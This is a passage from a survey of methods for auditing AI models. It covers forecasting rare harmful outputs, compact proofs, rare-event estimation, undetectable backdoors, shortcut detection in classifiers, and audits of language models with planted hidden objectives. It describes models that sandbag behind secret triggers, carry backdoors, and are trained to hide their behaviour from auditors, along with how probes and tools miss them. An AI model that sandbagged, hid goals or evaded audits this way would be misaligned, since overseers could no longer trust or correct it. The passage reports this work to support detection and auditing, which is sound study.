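| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

An ordinary test with one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing. In general, the method assumes that the highest probability P(n) among n queries follows

−log P(n) = C × n^(−k)

and fits the constants C and k to the ten riskiest test queries. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The theory allows three patterns for the extremes of a distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution.

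The researchers tested the method on queries that another model had written to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

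The researchers also forecast whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under some of the many instructions businesses might give it. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 on questions where no test instruction had made the bad answer more likely than not, the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

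These results are useful, but they rest on the same assumption as the rule of three. Jones and colleagues drew their test and "deployment" queries from one source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. The "deployment" sets had at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test sets, whereas a popular model may receive billions of queries. The method also works only if the riskiest test queries resemble the ones that will cause trouble. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a certain password, test queries without the password may give no warning.

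### Using a mechanism to shorten a proof

A proof can cover every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody would think to test. The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to try every input, but there are usually far too many. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) showed how understanding a model's mechanism can make the proof shorter.

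Researchers trained 151 small networks to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks were transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but had only one layer. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to try them all. Average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

The researchers then studied how the networks worked. In a transformer, a component called attention determines how much information the network takes from each position in its input. These networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, so the largest usually received most of it. The networks then copied the number with the most attention.

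Knowing this structure, the researchers could prove that some inputs needed no separate check. Take the input 5, 20, 60, 12. If the network gives the right answer for simpler inputs such as 5, 5, 60, 12 and 20, 20, 60, 12, which keep the same largest and last numbers and have at most one other value, it must also be right for the original. The number of these simpler inputs grows roughly with the cube of the number of possible values, not the fourth power. Other proofs used more of the mechanism and needed still less arithmetic:

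| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven minimum accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use a cruder approximation of one part | about 2 million | 0.0003% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the proofs differ in how much of that accuracy they can guarantee. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the guarantee has to hold even if the missing part does as much damage as possible. Gross and colleagues found that small errors in approximating several parts of the network could, in the worst case, combine into an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They expect this to be an obstacle in larger networks too, because there may be no short explanation of why the errors do not build up.

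A compact proof is also a severe test of an explanation, because a wrong account of the mechanism will generally not produce a short proof with a strong guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any causal account of how a model works, however researchers arrived at it.

The method does not yet work on models near the size of those people use. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), work on proofs of this kind still deals with small models because the techniques are hard to scale. In *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, trained tiny networks on simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list, and tried to derive their accuracy from their weights. For a network with 10 weights, researchers needed only a handful of calculations to find that it would err about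 once in 13,000 inputs. The largest network they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights but did not succeed. They would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate that network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as random testing does.

### Checking that an explanation holds for nearby inputs

Other researchers, working on larger models, have tried to prove only that an explanation remains valid when the input changes slightly. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied SAEs and similar networks that stand in for part of a language model. In one example, an auditor reads the features active on a request about growing a pathogen and sees that "culture" has its biological sense. After someone replaces a word with a synonym, the strongest features relate to workplace culture,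 and an auditor relying on them would let the request through.

Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 strongest features before and after changes to a model's input. They divided the number of features that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in at least one, so identical lists would score 1. When they replaced a single word in the input to models from five open families, the average score across layers ranged from 0.37 to 0.79.

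They then calculated upper limits on how far an SAE's reconstruction could differ from the real activation for any input in a region around the original. Retraining an SAE for one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, lowered this limit by about 90 per cent. Yet only two or three of the 20 strongest features were certain to remain among the strongest throughout the region. This may not be a flaw in the SAE, because GPT-2 itself changed its next-word prediction for 21 per cent of the single-word replacements, and an accurate explanation should change when the model's behaviour does.

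Ladner and Althoff had to treat each layer separately because their tools cannot yet handle a whole language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers similar guarantees for attention. For example, its method can certify that the same few positions receive the most attention for every input within a set distance of the original. An auditor could use such a result to decide how far to trust an explanation, but the result does not cover inputs beyond that distance.

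### Estimating rare outputs from the inside

An auditor who cannot get a proof may settle for a good estimate. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how well the probability of an output too rare to appear in testing can be estimated. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random text. For each combination, they chose 256 tokens that the model ranks first with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

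One group of methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the rare output more likely and correcting for the search, and another used activations. The better activation method relied on the idea that a rare event may be a combination of less rare ones. If one loan applicant in 1,000 has an income in a foreign currency, one in 1,000 has an unusually long address, and the two are independent, then one in a million has both. A bank could work this out from 10,000 applications even if none of them combined the two.

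Wu and Hilton split each of their 65,536 activations into two uncorrelated parts and paired every first part with every second part, which gave them about 4.3 billion artificial activations. They then counted how many of these would produce the rare token. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

Wu and Hilton still think activation methods are worth pursuing, because importance sampling depends on finding inputs that trigger the behaviour. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that turns its input into 256 seemingly random bits. Finding an input that gives a particular output is practically impossible, but anyone who knows what the model does can estimate the probability at 1 in 2²⁵⁶. A similar problem could arise with a model that behaved well until it saw some obscure sign that testing was over.

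Pairing the parts of activations can give wrong estimates because uncorrelated parts are not necessarily independent. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that pairing tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities. Their own method moves a population of activations step by step towards the region that produces the rare output and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. When overestimates and underestimates counted as equally bad, it did better than pairing on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. If underestimates counted as much worse, pairing could do better. An estimate that errs on the high side may well be better for an audit of catastrophic failures.

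The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since tried to make estimates from the weights alone. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with the averages of the inputs, how they vary together, and finer details of their distribution. They calculate how each layer changes these quantities, through to the output, without running the network on any input. They proved that for a network with a fixed number of layers and n units in each, the method can reach a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling when n is large and the required accuracy is high enough. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 units each, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did.

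Mechanistic estimation's advantage over sampling was greatest for rare events. An auditor with enough computing power for a million samples can learn almost nothing from sampling about events much rarer than one in a million. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with similar computing power, mechanistic estimation sometimes came within 30 per cent of the true probability for events 100 times rarer than that.

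But these networks had random weights and had not been trained. Training creates specific patterns that the method does not track. The centre says it must learn to handle these patterns before the work has any practical use. It eventually hopes to detect models that behave well on every training input but would misbehave on others. The experience with 432 weights suggests that such detection is a long way off.

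### Backdoors that no efficient examiner can find

We have assumed so far that nobody is trying to deceive the auditor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan model. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden way to change the model's decision. With a secret key, the company can slightly alter any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

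Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They prove two main results, which in slightly simplified form are:

- **Limit on testing.** If one-way functions exist, then every training procedure has a backdoored version that no efficient examiner with black-box access can detect. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse.
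- **Limit on inspection.** If certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve, then a particular training method called Random Fourier Features has a backdoored version that no efficient examiner can detect, even with the complete weights and training data.

Nobody has proved either assumption, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. An examiner who could reliably find these backdoors could also solve problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve.

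Even someone who has the full description of the altered model cannot efficiently find a single input on which it differs from the original, unless they have the key. Testing is therefore not a practical way to find the backdoor. Inspecting the description might still reveal the backdoor's machinery, because the researchers made no effort to hide it there.

The result about inspection rules out detecting the backdoor by examining the model itself, but only for a much narrower class of models. It covers networks with one hidden layer trained by the Random Fourier Features algorithm, which keeps that layer's random weights fixed and learns only the final layer. The dishonest trainer follows the algorithm exactly and tampers only with the source of random numbers. The paper gives a similar result for another kind of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. It leaves open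 whether such a backdoor could survive the further training that most networks go through. This backdoor also has a practical weakness, because anyone who sees an application before and after the alteration can work out the key and use it on other applications.

The theorems show that some backdoors can escape detection, but not that all of them do. For example, Goldwasser and colleagues think that an attacker who only plants bad examples in the training data would probably leave detectable traces. The theorems also don't imply that faults from honest training are undetectable in the same way, since the undetectable backdoors depend on a deliberately planted secret. An examiner may therefore find many real faults. But if the bank distrusts the company that trained its model, a clean report from tests and inspection cannot in general prove that the model has no backdoor.

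The bank has other protections. It could supply the random numbers itself and require a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure, though this is costly and does not help if the company also designs the procedure. It could add random noise to each application several times and average the results, which blocks small alterations but not large ones. It could also train the network a little more, but this may do nothing. The researchers show how to build networks that the usual kind of further training leaves unchanged.

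### Why ordinary software is easier to verify

Engineers can sometimes prove that a conventional program is correct for every possible input. For a sorting program, they can define "correct" exactly: the output is in ascending order and contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. They can then show from the code that this holds for lists of any length. The proof assumes that the computer works as expected and that the definition is right, but anyone can read the definition and object to it.

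Gross and colleagues could prove something about their networks partly because the task, "output the largest of four numbers", is just as exactly defined. The bank has no such definition of fairness. It could try to prove something narrower, such as that changing only the address never changes the recommendation. But other details, such as schools, employers and telephone numbers, can also reveal the district. The bank could add these to the definition, but it would never know whether the list was complete.

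Wu and Hilton suggest using another model's output to define a vague property exactly. For example, a program could count as buggy if OpenAI's GPT-4 classifies it as containing bugs. An auditor could then estimate how often a model writes buggy code by this definition. But GPT-4 makes mistakes, so the definition is only another proxy.

Programmers also divide code into parts with clear jobs, which they can verify separately. Training is not designed to produce such a structure. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proposes designing models so that claims about their mechanisms are easier to check. Researchers can use a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, to check whether a small part of a network makes the same decision as a simple reference program on every input in a stated set. The paper explicitly does not aim to verify whole language models.

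Estimating a failure rate also requires an exact description of how likely each input is. Gross and colleagues made every sequence of four numbers equally likely, Wu and Hilton drew each token independently, and the Alignment Research Center drew random numbers from a bell curve. Nobody can describe a bank's loan applications for next year that exactly. A proof covering every possible application would avoid the problem, but nobody knows how to produce one for a language model.

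## Image and medical classifiers: faults that explanations caught or missed

Nobody can prove that a large model will behave well, so the case for inspecting models depends largely on whether inspection finds real faults. The longest record of such inspection comes from classifiers, which sort inputs such as images or patient records into categories. Most of the classic studies date from 2015 to 2022 and used models much smaller than today's language models.

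Most of the faults are shortcuts, cues that correlate with the right answer in the training data but are not what the developer wants the model to use. Researchers also call reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

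### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

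The project also tried a less accurate system that learned readable rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of these rules gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to send them home would have put them in great danger.

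Nobody found this rule inside the neural networks, but the team assumed the networks had learned it too. The team knew several ways to correct the asthma problem but worried about similar patterns it could not see, so it chose logistic regression for use with patients.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients. They trained a model that calculates risk by adding values from separate graphs, one for each of 46 facts about the patient and one for each of ten pairs of facts. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects that the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but did not confirm it.

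People confirmed the asthma fault from knowledge of hospital practice, not from an experiment on the model. Test scores could not have revealed it, because a model scores better if it predicts that patients with asthma will survive. The same prediction would probably have improved scores on data from another hospital if that hospital also sent such patients to intensive care. Whether the pattern is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describes it as acceptable for a health insurer but in need of repair before anyone uses the model to decide on treatment.

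The case is good evidence for using models that people can read, as Rudin recommends, but much weaker evidence for using tools meant to explain opaque models.

### The tag on the horse pictures

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) inspected and compared two classifiers that people cannot read directly. One was a neural network and the other used an older technique called Fisher vectors. On a public collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object, both were about equally good at recognising horses, with average precision of 81.6 per cent for the neural network and 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier.

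The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that divides a model's output score among the pixels. The neural network's saliency maps highlighted the horse and rider. Some of the older model's maps highlighted the bottom left-hand corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the tags.

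Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the fault by editing the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the older model no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the model classified the car as a horse. The neural network's prediction barely changed when they removed the tag. The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures and had the same tags, so relying on the tag raised the older model's test score.

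The neural network had its own fault, which the researchers missed when they looked through saliency maps for all 20 categories but found with SpRAy, a program that groups similar maps. The groups for aeroplanes showed that the network sometimes relied on padding, the strips that software adds to make a photograph square. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. This is perhaps the best example from these studies of an explanation method finding an unsuspected fault.

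SpRAy has had mixed results since. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested it with few training images, almost all of which fitted the shortcut. It struggled when features were complex and when very few images contradicted the shortcut. The second weakness matters because that is when a model is especially likely to learn the shortcut.

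### Chest X-rays

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in much the same way. Their 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and their 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between these sources, medical or not, could therefore help a network get the right answer.

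The networks did very well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. A behavioural test therefore revealed the problem first. The researchers then checked other explanations and found that simpler models generalised no better, and that the gap remained when an X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

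Inspecting the networks suggested which cues they used. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers trained another network to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but often changed the side markers and image borders too.

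DeGrave and colleagues confirmed that the markers mattered to the model by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, none lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds more. In another test, moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in positive X-rays, multiplied the odds by about 700.

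Testing on outside data exposed the problem, but it can miss shortcuts that work in more than one place. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals as well as at the original one. If men are more likely to test positive at both, a network can use sex as a cue and keep its score. The difference in patient positioning also carried over to the Spanish data. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease. That is a rough estimate, but the outside test alone gave no reason to doubt the half of the performance that remained in that test.

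Another approach is to check the data before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes detectors for particular shortcuts. These detectors showed that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a popular open dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This approach can find only the shortcuts for which someone has built a detector.

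### Saliency maps that barely depend on the model

A saliency map can look convincing without describing the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that if a map shows what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random numbers in 17 steps, working back from the output to the input. They did the same with smaller networks that recognised handwritten digits or items of clothing. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

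When the network's weights were randomised, maps based on plain gradients changed substantially, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. Maps from Guided BackProp, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, did not change even when all the weights were random.

Several other methods gave ambiguous results. The simplest of them scores each pixel as

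pixel value × gradient

When the researchers randomised the weights, the pattern of positive and negative scores changed almost immediately, but a viewer could still make out the bird from the original photograph. The picture shows through because each score is the gradient multiplied by the pixel's value, so a pixel with a value of zero scores zero whatever the gradient. Adebayo and colleagues got strikingly similar images from an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without a trained model. Someone who sees a neatly outlined bird may conclude that the model recognised it, but a model that had learned nothing would produce much the same map.

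LRP has a similar weakness. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that LRP maps still showed a bird's outline after several blocks of a network's weights were made random. The horse finding still holds, because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by editing pictures. But their reassuring maps are less informative, because when a map highlights the horse, the model may be using the horse or the method may just be tracing the most prominent object.

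The 2018 test can also be too strict. If a photograph contains only one object, a good map for a trained network and a meaningless map for a random one may both highlight that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided BackProp highlighted the right object, and its maps for trained and random networks looked different. So the results depend on the task, and a method that fails the original test may still be useful for some tasks. Researchers still use the test on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

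### Finding a cue that nobody mentioned

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people who don't already suspect a shortcut. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection, they added a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the images in one category. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to images from other categories made it assign more than 85 per cent of them to the linked category. They counted a model as sound only if that figure was below 10 per cent for every cue.

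The researchers first compared saliency maps by a measure of visual similarity, on which 1 means identical and 0.2 to 0.4 means weakly similar. For hand X-rays, they found:

- When the faulty model saw the tag, the maps from four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. For the blurred background, the scores were just 0.13 to 0.21.
- When a sound model saw the tag, the maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to the ideal map of the faulty one. An auditor could easily have accused the sound model of using the tag.
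- On images without the tag, maps from the faulty and sound models scored 0.35 to 0.39 for similarity to each other with three methods, and 0.75 with Guided BackProp.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last result that the maps would not alert an auditor who did not know about the tag. On their scale, the maps from three of the methods did seem to differ noticeably from those of a sound model. But an auditor normally has no sound copy of the model to compare it with, and would not know what the difference meant.

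The researchers also tested concept scores, which measure how sensitive a model's output is to a concept that the user supplies through example images. These scores detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. Scores for other concepts, such as the wrist, did not indicate that the model relied on a tag.

Finally, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts and did not warn the others. The median ratings were:

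| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When participants had no warning, explanations lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, so they may have made participants somewhat more cautious. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and participants who saw influential training images gave the sound model the same rating. Only participants given both a warning and concept scores tended to reject the faulty model.

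*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also studied cues unknown to the user, but it scored explanations differently and reached a less pessimistic conclusion, that some methods may be effective.

Saliency maps may also add little in everyday use. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent unaided, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both a prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. However, the experiment tested diagnosis of individual scans, which is a different task from finding a fault in the model.

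### Why the two kinds of evidence clash

*The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) still cites the horse and X-ray studies as evidence that closer analysis can detect shortcuts that benchmarks miss. The studies clearly support that claim, but they don't show how often inspection works, because researchers write papers about the faults they find, and nobody knows how many inspections found nothing or overlooked a fault. Controlled experiments can measure the success rate because the researchers know which models are faulty, although a planted tag may be easier or harder to find than a natural shortcut.

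Only about a quarter of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, whereas specialists carried out the case studies and could follow up anything odd. These specialists often had a good idea of what to look for. Doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and DeGrave and colleagues knew of an earlier study in which models had used text on X-rays to detect pneumonia. *Mask of Truth*, a 2025 study of medical images, notes that methods for detecting biases often look for a single type and rely on prior knowledge of it.

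Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of images. Anyone who looked at saliency maps for a few dozen horse pictures would probably have seen several with tags. Adebayo and colleagues simulated an unknown cue by using images that did not contain it, so the saliency maps had no cue to highlight. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows the same problem with a classifier that had learned to use a red patch to tell sheep from cows. The classifier labelled a sheep without the patch as a cow, and Grad-CAM could not show why. The researchers found the patch by tracing the mistake to an influential training image.

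Whether a saliency map exposes a fault also depends on the type of cue. A tag in the corner of an X-ray stands out on the map, but if a model relies on the contrast of the whole image, the map may highlight the lungs and falsely reassure the doctor.

Explanations are fairly good at helping to confirm a suspicion that a model uses a visible cue, but they are often unnecessary for this. Anyone who suspects the source tag, for example, can cut it out of the picture and see whether the prediction changes. Explanations could add most when nobody suspects a fault, but that is where the controlled evidence for them is weakest. The source tag and the blue padding show that explanations can reveal unknown faults, but not that an auditor can rely on them to do so.

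### Newer ways to search

Recent methods for finding faults try to rely less on a person noticing something in a single map. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers*, look for sounds that recur in the explanations of many predictions and list them for people to check. Their method revealed, for example, that a model was using laughter to detect applause.

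Another approach generates a slightly altered image that changes the classifier's decision. A person or another model then judges whether the alteration should have mattered, and the developer uses these judgements to retrain the classifier. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) reports that this removed shortcuts better than alternative methods on five datasets, without anyone having to identify the shortcuts beforehand. Delzer and Bender also found it the most consistently effective of the methods they compared, although Bender had helped to develop it.

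These results are encouraging, but Bolaños and colleagues, like Delzer and Bender, controlled which correlations were in their data and so knew which cues were shortcuts. With a real model, someone has to decide whether a recurring sound or an altered patch is a legitimate cue, and this can require knowledge that is in neither the model nor the data. In the pneumonia case, it required knowing how hospitals treated patients with asthma.

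## Experiments on language models with planted faults

Researchers can plant faults in language models, as they did with the added cues in image classifiers, and measure how often auditors find them. They train a model to behave in some unwanted way, usually train it further to hide this, and give it to auditors who do not know what to look for. They can then compare the results auditors get using different tools.

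Researchers call a model with a planted fault a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study as stand-ins for other species. They call the search for the fault an alignment audit, a term that also covers searches of real models before release. They usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. The data may be sample conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, or invented documents that describe the model as having it.

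### Audits by human teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a language model with a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the reward models that grade answers during training. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes their success to inspecting sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. So people using interpretability tools can find an objective that nobody has told them about. But the experiment cannot show how much the SAEs added, because it used only one model and the teams had several techniques available.

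Auditors did much worse in a later game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that sandbag, meaning they hide what they can do. Such a model could pass a safety test by appearing to lack a dangerous ability. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging.

The red team made two of the models by training a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights to imitate a much weaker model with 8 billion. One, Cedar, imitated the weaker model on a wide range of tasks unless its input began with a secret string. The other, Oak, did so only on hacking puzzles, and only when the description of its software tools had the usual four-space indentation. With two spaces, it performed at full strength. The red team could use these triggers to prove that both models still had their full abilities.

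The other three models were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd behaviours to provoke false alarms. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was the weak model with extra layers that did nothing.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes for deception, which it trained on activations recorded while each model played an honest or a dishonest character. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged Oak, but it also flagged all three harmless models and concluded that only Cedar, the other harmful model, was fit for use.

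Most of the wrong judgements came from the transcripts and prompts. Cedar's mistakes were ones that a weaker model really makes, so they looked natural, while the harmless models' habits looked suspicious. An AI agent helping to read the transcripts even treated Baobab's accuracy of 49.9 per cent as a possible attempt to look neither too weak nor too strong.

The probes had pointed to Cedar, whose deception scores were high on many tasks, more consistently than any other model's. But the probes also responded to double negatives, and the blue team could not establish whether they were detecting deception, so it gave them little weight. This caution was partly justified. The team rightly ignored Oak's probe scores, which did not rise when it told Oak to underperform on purpose.

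The blue team then had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. It fine-tuned a model on a single correct answer to a test question and checked whether its score on the whole test improved. One example should do little for a model that lacks an ability, but it may be enough to bring out an ability that a sandbagging model already has. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team identified it as a sandbagger. The team also correctly cleared Maple, but it became less suspicious of Oak and still suspected Baobab and Yew, so two of its five answers were correct.

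It had run out of time to try this method on the hacking puzzles. Taylor and colleagues later found that one example would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points, probably enough to expose it. However, the method can also give false alarms. One example raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points.

A game with five models and one blue team is too small to establish a detection rate, and the red team was trying hard to win. In an easier trial game, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and cleared all three harmless models. Taylor and colleagues think that faults arising by accident may be easier to detect than those a red team trains in directly. But training may unlock a password-protected ability more easily than one that a model hides to pursue a goal. A model instructed to deceive can also mislead an audit.

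### An automated investigator

People cannot repeat an audit once they know which fault was planted. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, that could start each audit afresh. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, including flattery, inventing citations, subtly favouring Russia's interests and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

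The researchers made 56 models, four for each behaviour. Of each four, two learned the behaviour from conversations and two from documents. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. An automated process searched for prompts that made a model describe its hidden behaviour, and another model rewrote the confessions to remove the revealing parts. The milder version of this training taught the models to imitate the rewritten answers. The stronger version, which used a method called KTO, also penalised the original confessions.

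In each run, the agent investigated one model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model. The researchers added one tool at a time and did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

The most successful tools were black-box ones:

- **Text completion:** the model continues a piece of raw text, without the formatting that marks a conversation.
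- **User sampling:** the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's.
- **Prefilling:** the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there.

These did no better than chat when the agent had to think up the inputs itself, but they helped a great deal with scaffolding, in which a second model generated many varied inputs and gave the agent all the results.

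| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |

The white-box tools were SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer into the words they would favour if the model stopped there. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

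| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success from white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Milder | +0.9 points (33.5% to 34.4%) |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The two best methods were activation oracles and steering towards the activations that accompany a confession. Each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any of the four kinds of model. Steering towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent.

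The black-box results varied just as much. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training. This may be because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour writes more of them. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 did worse than chat. Nobody knows which kind of model is most like a future one with a real fault, so the overall ranking of the tools could change.

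These success rates are also inflated for every tool, because the agent had ten chances to name each planted behaviour and knew that every model had one. The results therefore don't measure false alarms, which were the blue team's main problem in the sandbagging game.

### Why good evidence can fail to help

A tool can provide accurate evidence without improving an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

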